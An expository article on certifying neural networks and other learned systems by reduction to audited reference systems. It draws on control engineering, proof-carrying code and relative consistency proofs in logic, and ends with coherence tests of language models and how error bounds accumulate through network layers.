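# Certifying Learned Systems by Reduction to Audited Reference Systems

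## What does it mean to certify a learned system through a reference system?

Certification by reduction supports a claim about a system that is hard to inspect by relating it to a simpler one that people have already checked. The system to be certified is a learned system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than being written by hand. The simpler one is the reference system. To audit it is to examine it, by proof, inspection or testing, and so gain grounds for believing it has some property. A reduction is an argument that the learned system has the property if the reference system does. Arguments of this kind are older than machine learning. Logicians prove that one theory is free of contradiction if another is, and programmers have shipped code with checkable proofs of safety since the 1990s.

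Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) give an example from control engineering in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. They simulated a stirred chemical tank whose controller adjusts the feed every half minute and must keep four concentrations between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The reference system is a model predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead using a mathematical model of the tank, carries out the first step, then measures and plans again. Engineers can prove that a well-designed controller of this kind never steers the tank into a state from which no acceptable plan exists. Each decision takes this controller about 21 milliseconds on a laptop, while a small neural network that imitates it takes 0.59 milliseconds, roughly 35 times less. The question is whether the proof still covers the tank once the network replaces the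 controller.

Alsmeier and colleagues first design the controller to tolerate disturbances up to a bound ε, which they set at 0.05, a tenth of the feed's permitted range. They treat any gap between the network's command and the controller's as such a disturbance, like the error from a faulty valve. The controller tolerates these disturbances because it plans against limits slightly tighter than the real ones.

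It remains to show that the network never misses by more than ε. At the training points they allow a miss of at most 0.01. Between training points they rely on Lipschitz constants, which cap how much an output can change per unit of change in the input: 3.15 for the controller and 3.5 for the network. If a state lies at distance d from a training point, neither output can have moved far since that point, so

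error ≤ (3.15 + 3.5) · d + 0.01

and the error stays within 0.05 as long as d is at most 0.006. Covering the controller's working region that densely took 6.4 million training points. Over 16,000 decisions in 100 simulated runs, the largest error was below 0.001 and every concentration stayed within its limits.

### The argument in three premises

Call the reference R, the learned system L and the property P. The link is the relation that someone has shown to hold between L and R, and the domain D is the set of inputs over which they have shown it. The argument then runs:

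1. R has P on D.
2. The link holds between L and R on D. It might be equality of outputs, or outputs within ε of each other.
3. The link preserves P: if R has P and the link holds, L has P as well.

So L has P on D. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) use this scheme in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* to verify large networks through smaller ones, and they note that the inference is modus ponens. The difficulty is in establishing the premises, since any one of them can be false while the others are true.

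If R lacks P, a perfect copy of R lacks it too. The reactor's audit depends on how strongly a change in the feed affects the concentrations, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated numerically. If the true effect were larger than their estimate, the controller's safety margin would be too small, and imitating the controller more accurately would not fix that.

The link can also fail because a network can match the controller at all 6.4 million training points and still differ from it between them. The inequality above excludes this only where the controller's response varies smoothly, and a predictive controller can change its behaviour abruptly when a new limit starts to bind. The theorem therefore requires a nearby training point in the same smooth region, which a dense grid does not ensure, as Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge. The constant 3.15 is also less certain because it comes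 from slopes measured at 10,000 points, a sample that can miss the steepest slope. The network's constant is more reliable because it is calculated from the weights.

Finally, L can be unsafe even when R is safe and L is close to it. An ordinary predictive controller often runs a plant right up against a limit because running it there is cheapest, and a slightly inaccurate copy then crosses that limit. Closeness preserves safety in the reactor only because the designers built a margin into R, and training must be able to bring L's error within that margin. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) made the same kind of argument for another reactor in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They calculated that an older robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, while their own tolerated 0.0051.

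A learned system can also be linked to its reference by refinement rather than closeness, which means that everything the system can do is something the reference could also do. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a control envelope as its reference, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation without choosing among them. For a car following another at constant speed, the envelope gives the accelerations allowed at each distance and closing speed, and a proof shows that a car that keeps to them never hits the one in front, however long the trip. A network may then choose among the permitted accelerations for comfort or fuel economy. No margin for error is needed, because the proof already covers every permitted choice.

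The example also shows why D must be chosen carefully in any system with feedback. The car's next situation depends on what the network does now, so a guarantee on D is of little use if the network can drive the car out of D. Teuber and colleagues take D to be an invariant, a set of situations that the car cannot leave while it follows the envelope. They require nothing of the network outside that set, since the envelope's own guarantee does not hold there either.

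### Networks and the tools that check them

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple numerical steps. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds constants b and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, called the activation, to give φ(Wh + b). Training adjusts b and the entries of W, which are called weights. Each number in a layer's output is the value of one neuron. A common activation is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and verification tools use this structure.

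The reactor's network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, with about 2,300 adjustable numbers. Large language models are far larger and mostly use a design called the transformer, which represents text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. A transformer layer combines several attention heads with an ordinary feed-forward block. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other positions it can access, then adds a mix of their contents in those proportions.

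A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. For networks, it usually pairs a precondition on the inputs with a postcondition on the outputs, so that every input meeting the precondition must produce an output meeting the postcondition (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives a toy example in which a network imitates a car's fixed braking rule, "always brake with strength B". The specification requires the network to brake at least that hard whenever the distance to the car in front exceeds v²/2B, where v is the closing speed. Proving the car safe also requires showing that the specification still holds after conversion between sensor readings and the scaled numbers the network works with, and that a car braking in this way never collides.

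To check a specification, a constraint solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but produces an output that breaks the postcondition. Many such tools build on SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving, which decides whether any choice of values makes a formula of logic and arithmetic true. For ReLU networks, the solver may have to consider both the flat and the sloping side of each neuron, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If the solver finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network. If it reports that none exists, the user must either trust the solver or ask for a proof and run it through a proof checker, a much simpler program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

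### Where the reference comes from

In the reactor example, the reference system R came first, and the learned system L was trained to copy it. This order makes the audit easiest, because engineers can design R to be provable. They must still show the link between L and R afterwards, because training pushes L towards R without guaranteeing how close it gets. A control envelope also comes before the network, although the network need not imitate it.

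Other reference systems, such as a smaller network, a decision tree or a program, are extracted from the trained network itself in the hope that they will be easier to check. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons whose values fall in similar ranges, then widen the smaller network's outputs into intervals guaranteed to contain the original's outputs. If every output in those intervals meets the specification, so does every output of the original. The construction guarantees this link between the two networks, but the audit can still fail because the intervals may be wide enough to include bad outputs that the original never produces. In that case, one can merge fewer neurons and try again. Their proposal is a formal design, and they have not yet reported measurements.

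A developer may also want to avoid repeating an audit when an audited network is updated, perhaps by retraining or compression. The natural link between the two versions is ε-equivalence, which means that their outputs are within ε of each other on the same input. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the standard format for verification queries can refer to only one network at a time, so comparing two requires special tools. A deeper problem is that the older version may be just as opaque as the new one, with an audit that is only a record of passed tests.

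### Proofs, samples and single outputs

Hertneck and colleagues argued from the same premises as Alsmeier and colleagues but tested the link on a sample. They simulated 34,980 runs from random starting states and checked whether the network stayed within 0.0051 of the controller throughout each run. It did in 99.87 per cent of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the rate observed over n independent runs differs from the true rate by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For 34,980 runs and 99 per cent confidence, t is just under 0.009, so they could state with that confidence that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99 per cent of starting states.

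This is much weaker than a proof over D. The 99 per cent applies to starting states drawn uniformly at random. It need not hold for a plant that often starts from unusual states, still less if an adversary picks the worst case. The network exceeded the bound in about 45 of the simulated runs. But sampling needs no Lipschitz constant for the controller or the network, and the number of runs required by Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how many variables describe the plant. The grid of Alsmeier and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of variables. With four concentrations, halving the permitted distance to a training point multiplies the number of points by about sixteen.

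A separate choice is whether to certify the system itself or only its individual outputs. Teuber and colleagues use their envelope to derive a formula for whether a given acceleration is permitted in a given situation. A car could check each command against the formula as it drives, but each check would certify only that command. Teuber and colleagues instead certify the network by proving that it satisfies the formula in every situation in D.

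If a system is too large to verify, certifying its outputs may be the only option. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker, and then proved the compression code correct for every possible input. The proof covers the program but not the AI, so the AI's next program would need its own proof. The method also requires a specification for the output, which is easy to write for compression but hard to write for something like medical advice.

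### Proof-carrying code and the trusted base

The practice of sending a proof along with a program goes back to *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996). The paper addresses how the kernel, the core of an operating system, can safely run code from an untrusted supplier. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, for example which parts of memory such code may read or write. A mechanical procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical formula, and if the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The supplier finds a proof and ships it with the program. The kernel recomputes the formula, checks the proof against it, and runs the program if the proof is valid. For small filters that sort network traffic, this one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks.

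Proof-carrying code requires the supplier of a program to find a proof that it is safe, which can be very hard. The user only has to check the proof, which is routine, and need not care how it was found. Necula adds in *Proof-Carrying Code* that tampering is either detected or harmless, because a changed program yields a changed formula for the proof to establish, and if the proof still fits, the changed program is safe too. The user doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced the program either. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that a verified compiler needs one proof covering all its translations, whereas a certifying compiler attaches a proof to each. Such a proof is a certificate, a record of evidence that someone else can check without trusting its producer.

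The user must still trust everything that has to be correct for the conclusion to hold, which is called the trusted base. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, traces the concept to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. In proof-carrying code, the trusted base includes the safety policy, the procedure that computes the formula, and the checker. Researchers have tried hard to shrink the checker, and the survey cites a checker for machine code that Appel and colleagues reduced to fewer than 2,700 lines.

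Even a small proof checker can have bugs. Recent projects bring proof-carrying code to Linux, whose kernel rejects some safe programs because its built-in analysis is too coarse. For instance, the analysis may establish that a starting position and a length each lie between 0 and 800, but not that they always add up to 800. A supplier can now send a proof of the missing fact. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, examined the roughly 5,000-line checker for these proofs and found 13 bugs, including proof steps that the checker accepted without checking them. They could get unsafe programs past the checker by forging certificates. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct in Lean, and they list what a user must still trust, including their formal account of computer arithmetic, the part of the kernel that generates the statements to be proved, and the C compiler.

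Lean's own checker also belongs on that list. On 28 July Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. One defence is to run several independently written checkers, because disagreements between them expose errors that one alone would miss (Lean, 2026). An independent checker called nanoda did not have the July bug, but the researcher who found that bug showed that a single crafted proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

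The same has happened in network verification. Solvers for networks have programming and rounding errors. Komendantskaya recounts how researchers first made one solver, Marabou, produce proofs, then worried about rounding in the program that checked those proofs, and finally wrote a checker with exact arithmetic and proved it correct. Even then, the proof may be about a slightly different network from the one in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that solvers work on a translated copy of the network, and often model its arithmetic with exact real numbers where the running network rounds.

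Certifying a system by reduction requires trusting the reference and its audit as well. For the reactor, that includes the chemical model, the estimated constants and the region of safe states that Alsmeier and colleagues approximated on a grid. Someone with the network and its training data could recompute the network's errors at all 6.4 million points and derive its Lipschitz constant from the weights. The controller's Lipschitz constant is harder to confirm, because measuring more slopes can reveal that 3.15 is too low but can't prove that it is high enough.

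## Can internal consistency be established by reduction?

Mathematicians faced the problem of trusting a reference when they used one theory to argue that another was consistent. A theory is consistent if its axioms never lead to both a statement and its negation. Deriving theorems without finding a contradiction cannot establish consistency, because the next theorem may contradict an earlier one.

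In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently developed a geometry that could be suspected of inconsistency. They kept Euclid's other assumptions but allowed more than one parallel to a given line through a point off that line, where Euclid allows exactly one. In this hyperbolic geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees and there are no rectangles. Lobachevsky noticed that its trigonometry closely matches that of a sphere, and argued that any contradiction in the new geometry would lead to one in Euclid's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*, this seems to be the earliest attempt to prove one theory consistent by means of another.

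### A geometry inside a disc

Eugenio Beltrami gave a clearer argument in 1868, which Felix Klein later refined. UC Riverside's *Consistency and uniqueness of neutral geometries* works through it. The argument starts with a circle in the ordinary plane. A "point" means a point strictly inside the circle, and a "line" means a chord without its endpoints. Any two points then lie on exactly one line, as required. If AB is a chord and P is a point inside the circle but off the chord, the chord through P and A meets AB only at A, which is on the circle and so isn't a "point". The chord through P and B misses AB for the same reason, and infinitely many other chords through P also miss it, so the line AB has many parallels through P.

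Chords are short, while lines in hyperbolic geometry go on for ever, so the model needs its own measure of distance. If the chord through P and Q ends at S and T, the distance is

d(P, Q) = | log( (QS · PT) / (PS · QT) ) |

where QS, PT and so on are ordinary lengths. In a circle of radius 1, with P at the centre and Q at ordinary distance r from it, this comes to log((1 + r)/(1 − r)). That is 1.1 when r is 0.5, 2.9 when r is 0.9 and 7.6 when r is 0.999. The distance grows without limit as Q nears the edge, so a line never runs out.

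Suppose someone derived a contradiction in hyperbolic geometry. We could replace every term in the derivation with its meaning in the disc. The axioms would become theorems of Euclidean geometry about chords, and each inference would stay valid, because the rules of logic do not depend on what "point" and "line" stand for. The result would be a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. So if Euclidean geometry is consistent, hyperbolic geometry is too.

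Here Euclidean geometry is the reference R, hyperbolic geometry takes the place of L, and consistency is the property P. Logicians call the link an interpretation. *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool* (Hofweber, 2000) defines an interpretation of a theory T₁ in a theory T₂ as an assignment of an expression of T₂ to each basic term of T₁, so that T₂ proves the translation of every axiom of T₁. The translation may restrict "all" and "some" to objects of a certain kind, here the points inside the circle. T₁ is then consistent relative to T₂, meaning that T₁ is consistent if T₂ is. If the converse also holds, the theories are equiconsistent. The two geometries are equiconsistent, since mathematicians can also model the Euclidean plane on a curved surface in hyperbolic space.

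Equiconsistent theories can still contradict each other. Euclidean geometry proves that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, and hyperbolic geometry proves that they never do. Interpreting one theory in another shows that the first is consistent if the second is, but it doesn't show that the first is true.

### Hilbert's search for a direct proof

The disc leaves open whether Euclidean geometry is itself consistent. David Hilbert, who published a rigorous set of axioms for it in 1899, interpreted them in analysis, the theory of the real numbers. A point becomes a pair of numbers and a line becomes the set of solutions to a linear equation, so a contradiction in geometry would yield one in analysis. But analysis needed a consistency proof too. One could construct the real numbers from fractions, and fractions from whole numbers. Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*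 that Hilbert valued such constructions for teaching but rejected them as a final foundation. Richard Dedekind's version also relied on assumptions similar to those behind the paradoxes of set theory. Hilbert wanted a direct proof that did not rely on another theory, and made this the second of 23 problems he posed to mathematicians in 1900.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, by 1921 Hilbert had a plan to show that no formal proof ends in 0 = 1. This is a claim about strings, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols built by fixed rules. Hilbert hoped to establish it by finitary reasoning, which deals only with concrete signs, such as rows of strokes, and never with infinite totalities. One method started from a supposed proof of 0 = 1 and replaced each abstract term, such as "a number with property A", with an actual number. The method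 used 0 first, and if this made a line false, it used a number that did have the property instead. Once every starting line was a true statement about particular numbers, the proof could not end in 0 = 1. Wilhelm Ackermann tried to extend the method to analysis, and in 1928 Hilbert announced that the work was almost complete.

Two years later Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness theorems. Under the second, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a machine can recognise its axioms. Logicians believed that *Principia Mathematica*, the formal system of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, could reproduce all the finitary reasoning that Hilbert's group had used. If they were right, a finitary proof of its consistency could be carried out within *Principia* itself, which Gödel's theorem rules out. John von Neumann heard Gödel first announce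 incompleteness and soon found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

A consistency proof is still possible if it uses some principle that the theory lacks. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen found one for Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. His proof uses ordinals, which begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and continue past all the whole numbers with ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Gentzen assigned each proof in Peano arithmetic an ordinal below a limit called ε₀. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal, which could be repeated to produce an endless descent. As his extra principle, Gentzen assumed that every descent through these ordinals ends, and it follows that there is no proof of a contradiction.

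Gentzen's base theory adds this assumption to a much simplified arithmetic. It proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do, but it does not prove ordinary induction for every formula, which Peano arithmetic has as an axiom. Neither theory therefore proves everything the other does, although Gentzen's is stronger in the sense that it can interpret Peano arithmetic and not the reverse. A reference therefore need not be a restricted version of the system it is used to certify, but it does need to be easier to believe. How much Gentzen's proof adds to anyone's confidence in arithmetic depends on how readily they accept the assumption about descending ordinals.

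### What a proof-theoretic reduction shows

Hofweber asks what such results are worth philosophically. A theory T₁ is proof-theoretically reducible to T₂ if the two theories share enough arithmetic, a mechanical procedure turns any T₁ proof of a numerical equation into a T₂ proof of the same equation, and T₂ can prove that the procedure works. Since 0 = 1 is a numerical equation, a contradiction in T₁ would then produce one in T₂. Solomon Feferman's system W, which covers much of the mathematical analysis that scientists use, is proof-theoretically reducible to Peano arithmetic.

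Such a result does not make T₁ a special case of T₂ or show that they describe the same things. Logicians can interpret any theory with a mechanically recognisable list of axioms in Peano arithmetic plus the statement that the theory is consistent. That includes a formalised theory of physics, even though physics is not about numbers. A reduction also does not turn T₁ into a mere tool for proving results in T₂. If Hilbert had succeeded, mathematicians could have used the real numbers to prove finitary results, but that is not the purpose of the theory of real numbers.

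For Hofweber, a relative consistency proof has special philosophical importance only if consistency matters, the reference has some special status that the other theory lacks, and the reduction gives the other theory some of that status. Hofweber proposes arithmetic as the reference, on the view that its truths are objective. If another branch of mathematics rests on stipulations about its objects, a consistency proof in arithmetic would make it an objective fact that those stipulations are free of contradiction. This depends on a contested view of arithmetic, but the requirement for a difference in status applies to learned systems too. Linking a network to a reference that is no better understood shows at most that either both are consistent or neither is.

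### When can a network contradict itself?

A neural network is a function. It has no axioms and derives no theorems, and as a mathematical object it cannot contradict itself. Contradictions arise when people read its outputs as claims. If a language model answers yes to both "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris outside France?", it is still a valid function with one output for each input, but the two answers cannot both be true.

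Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, which break norms of consistency, from arational ones such as toasters, to which the norms do not apply. A belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states serve their purpose whenever they help predict the text, whether the text is true or false. Further training that rewards truthfulness can give these states a new purpose and make them beliefs. This argument assumes that the states represent the world, which other researchers doubt.

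A good text predictor should contradict itself when it continues the writings of two people who disagree. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests assigning the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role. An auditor can treat each answer as a probability or a preference and check whether the answers are consistent with each other, without deciding what the model believes.

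### How much consistency a close copy keeps

A network whose outputs equal the reference's is exactly as consistent as the reference. If an error bound guarantees only that its outputs are close to the reference's, the network may be less consistent. Suppose the reference gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.70 and no rain 0.30, and L is within 0.03 of it on each question. L might answer 0.73 and 0.33, which add up to 1.06, or 0.67 and 0.27, which add up to 0.94. The bound guarantees only that the sum is between 0.94 and 1.06.

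Someone trading at L's prices could profit from the excess by selling L one ticket for 0.73 that pays 1 if it rains and another for 0.33 that pays 1 if it does not. They would collect 1.06 and pay out exactly 1. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities someone gives to a finite set of events rule out a Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce them all.

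Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the largest profit a bettor can guarantee, per unit staked, equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest gap on any single event. The rain bets earn 0.06 on two tickets, or 0.03 per unit, which equals L's error. In general, if L is within ε of a coherent reference on every event, no bettor can guarantee more than ε per unit. The bettor's profit is what the same bets would earn at the reference's prices plus what L's mispricing adds. Because the reference is coherent, the bets at its prices earn nothing or lose money in at least one outcome, and the mispricing adds at most ε per unit staked. The sum of the probabilities can be off by much more, since errors of 0.03 on each of ten mutually exclusive outcomes can push the total to 1.3.

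The same result can refute a claimed link. If L's answers allow a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit, L cannot be within 0.03 of any coherent reference on those questions. An auditor can discover this without access to the reference and before knowing whether it rains.

A small error can make a system's preferences inconsistent. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. Suppose the reference values A, B and C at 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and L compares options in pairs, estimating each difference to within 0.03. L may correctly put A ahead of B by 0.01 and B ahead of C by 0.01, but put C ahead of A by 0.01, when in the reference A leads C by 0.02. L then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a trader could take it around this cycle indefinitely, charging a little for each swap. No cycle could arise if every difference in the reference were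 larger than 0.03, because L would then order each pair as the reference does. A system that gives each option a single score and ranks by score also cannot produce a cycle, however wrong the scores are.

### Tests of language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure to 15 language models. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of 14 events the next day, such as a fall of more than one standard deviation. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction, which should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's model therefore could not have been a close copy of any coherent forecaster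 on these questions.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied far less than coherence did. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

GPT-OSS-120B's coherence also depended on how the questions were asked. Irrelevant details could raise its incoherence tenfold, and even mentioning that the asker's phone battery was at 70 per cent raised it significantly. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once almost eliminated the incoherence, while questions that linked two stocks or several days increased it. A good score therefore applies only to the events and form of question tested. Adding events to the test can never lower the measured incoherence, and may raise it.

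Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that models can pass the simplest checks and fail harder ones. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from their track records whether one newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability should be

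0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate calls and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. The probabilities of "careful" and "careless" nearly always added up to 1, as did those in similar items, but the direct and implied answers often differed. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models.

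Potash worded some items three different ways to separate unstable answers from persistent inconsistency. Inconsistency persisted across wordings in Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol. Haiku's persistent gap would be almost nine percentage points for a probability near one half, though this estimate is imprecise and rests on only 83 cases. Averaging repeated answers does not remove a persistent gap. Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, partly because at least one answer must be wrong when two routes give different answers.

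The evidence on preferences is more mixed. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found GPT-3.5 almost perfectly consistent when it divided a budget between goods, but they offered it only two goods and relatively few budgets. Among the later studies Andrews surveys, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, which include transitivity. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of such axioms, though fewer in models that reasoned at greater length. Potash found no such benefit for probabilities. When rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. Certifying a model's consistency also would not reveal terrible beliefs or goals, since, as Andrews stresses, a model could have both and still satisfy every axiom.

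### Where the comparison with logic breaks down

Reductions in logic and in machine learning both yield conditional conclusions. Hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is, and a network is nearly coherent if its reference is coherent. In both fields, each reference needs support of its own. This creates a regress that ends only when something other than another reference supplies that support.

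Beltrami's disc covers every theorem of hyperbolic geometry, including those nobody has derived, because all of them follow from a short list of axioms by rules that remain valid under translation. A network's answers do not follow from axioms. Showing that it agrees with a coherent reference on a million questions does not establish that it will agree on the next one, unless a bound such as the reactor network's Lipschitz constant connects them. Inconsistency also has different consequences. In classical logic, a single contradiction lets a theory prove every statement, so consistency does not come in degrees. A forecaster whose probabilities add up to 1.06 is slightly exploitable but may still be useful.

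Gödel's theorem concerns what formal theories containing arithmetic can prove about themselves, so it does not directly limit what an auditor can check about a network. A network with finitely many possible inputs amounts to a finite table of answers. If the auditor knows how the questions are logically related, linear programming, a routine optimisation method, can decide whether the answers are coherent. The size of the table is an obstacle, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 fragments. Working out the logical relations can also be hard, and no algorithm can do it in every case if the questions may be any statements of arithmetic.

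Gödel's theorem does apply to the logic behind a proof checker such as Lean. If that logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so an auditor who relies on a Lean proof about a network has to take the logic's consistency on trust. Programming errors like the one that Lean's developers fixed in July are a more practical worry.

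## Which properties carry over from the reference to the learned system?

A proved link helps only if it preserves the property in question. Five links cover most cases. From strongest to weakest, they are identical outputs, refinement, outputs within a bound ε, the same top choice, and agreement on a random sample. This ranking is rough because a stronger link does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a network can refine its reference without giving outputs close to those the reference would pick, and two systems with nearly equal scores can make different choices.

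### Identical outputs

If L gives the same output as R on every input in D, then every statement that is true of R's outputs on D is also true of L's outputs on D.

Equal outputs do not guarantee that two systems compute them in the same way. A network can match its reference exactly and still answer too slowly for an aircraft that needs advice every second. Equality on D also guarantees nothing about inputs outside D, and D may contain fewer inputs than it seems to. Suppose R is a table with entries at 0, 1 and 2 that rounds any other input to the nearest entry. If D contains only those three inputs, a network can match R on all of D and still give a very different answer at 0.4, where R returns its entry for 0.

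### Refinement and its paradox

Refinement, the relation between a network and a control envelope, preserves any property of the form "nothing bad happens". If no run that R permits contains a crash, and R permits every run of L, then no run of L contains a crash. L can be safe even when R is not, because R may permit bad runs that L never takes, as with the widened intervals that Elboher and colleagues use.

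A learned system can refine R without being able to do everything R can. For example, the control envelope for cars lets a car keep a steady distance behind the one in front. A network that brakes at every opportunity refines this envelope, but its car keeps falling further behind.

The same loss of options can break security. Suppose a server holds a secret bit, and its specification lets it answer any request with 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. Someone who receives a 1 learns nothing, because the server could have sent a 1 with either secret. A program that always answers with the secret is a refinement of this specification, because each of its answers is permitted, but it reveals the secret. Security researchers call this the refinement paradox.

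The paradox arises because secrecy is a property of the whole set of runs. For every run with one secret, there must be another possible run with the other secret and the same answer. No single run can satisfy or violate that requirement, and the programmer broke it by removing runs.

Some properties that compare runs do carry over from R to L. In *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) defines a classifier as stable if its runs on an input and on slightly altered copies of that input all end in the same class. If R's runs meet this condition, so do L's, because every run of L is also a run of R. In general, refinement preserves properties that forbid certain combinations of runs, but not properties that require some further run to exist.

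The danger therefore lies in the choices the reference leaves open. For example, a lending rule might permit either decision for applicants with middling credit scores, wherever they live. A network could then approve all such applicants in one district and refuse all of them in another without breaking the rule. If R permits exactly one output for each input, L refines R exactly when their outputs are identical.

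### Outputs within a bound, and the margin rule

A network close to R keeps the properties that R satisfies by a large enough margin, as in the chemical reactor, but may lose those that R barely satisfies. Suppose an alarm must sound when a score passes 0.50. If R gives a dangerous input a score of 0.505, a network within 0.01 of R may give it 0.495, and the alarm would not sound.

The same reasoning shows when closeness preserves a choice. Suppose R scores one action at 0.59 and the runner-up at 0.41, a lead of 0.18. If every score moves by less than 0.09, the first action stays above 0.50 and the second stays below it, so L makes the same choice. In general, if R prefers action a to action b by a margin m and each of L's scores is within ε of R's, then

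L(a) − L(b) ≥ m − 2ε

The right-hand side is positive when ε is less than m/2. If ε is exactly 0.09, the two actions in the example could tie. The rule is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which the best score falls while the runner-up's rises. An error that raises all the scores equally does not change the choice, however large the error.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to copy the scores of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft when to turn. This was difficult because the best two pieces of advice had nearly equal scores in many situations. A network trained to minimise the average squared error reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the original's advice to turn. When they penalised errors more heavily for lowering the best score or raising one of the others, the network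 reproduced 90 to 94 per cent.

Finding a valid ε for two given networks is computationally hard, but having one can save an auditor work. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) used small networks, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, as references to show that 27 ACAS Xu networks, with six layers of 50, always output a turn command in a certain kind of encounter. Checking the small network was enough for 18 of the 27. The other nine cases were inconclusive and required verifying the original network.

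### How errors build up through layers

An auditor may find it easier to compare two networks one layer at a time. Suppose L and R both have n layers, and let εᵢ be the most that their i-th layers can differ when both receive the same input. Let Kᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of R's i-th layer . By the time the signal reaches layer i, the networks have already drifted apart by some amount eᵢ₋₁. The layer can multiply that gap by up to Kᵢ and add up to εᵢ of its own:

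eᵢ ≤ Kᵢ · eᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

The gap is zero at the start, because both networks receive the same input. Applying the inequality at each layer in turn gives

eₙ ≤ ε₁·K₂·K₃⋯Kₙ + ε₂·K₃⋯Kₙ + … + εₙ

So the total error is at most the sum of the layers' own errors, each multiplied by the constants of all the later layers. If every εᵢ is 0.01 and every constant is 2, the bound for three layers is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. For 24 layers it is 0.01 × (2²⁴ − 1), or about 168,000, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. If every constant were 1, the bound for 24 layers would be 0.24.

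The real error is usually much smaller than the bound, which is reached only if the layers' errors all add in the same direction and each passes through the steepest part of every later layer. The layer bounds alone don't exclude this case, so they can't certify a smaller error. Each εᵢ must also hold for the signals that L's earlier layers produce. These can differ from any that occur in R, so comparing the layers only on signals recorded from R does not cover the domain.

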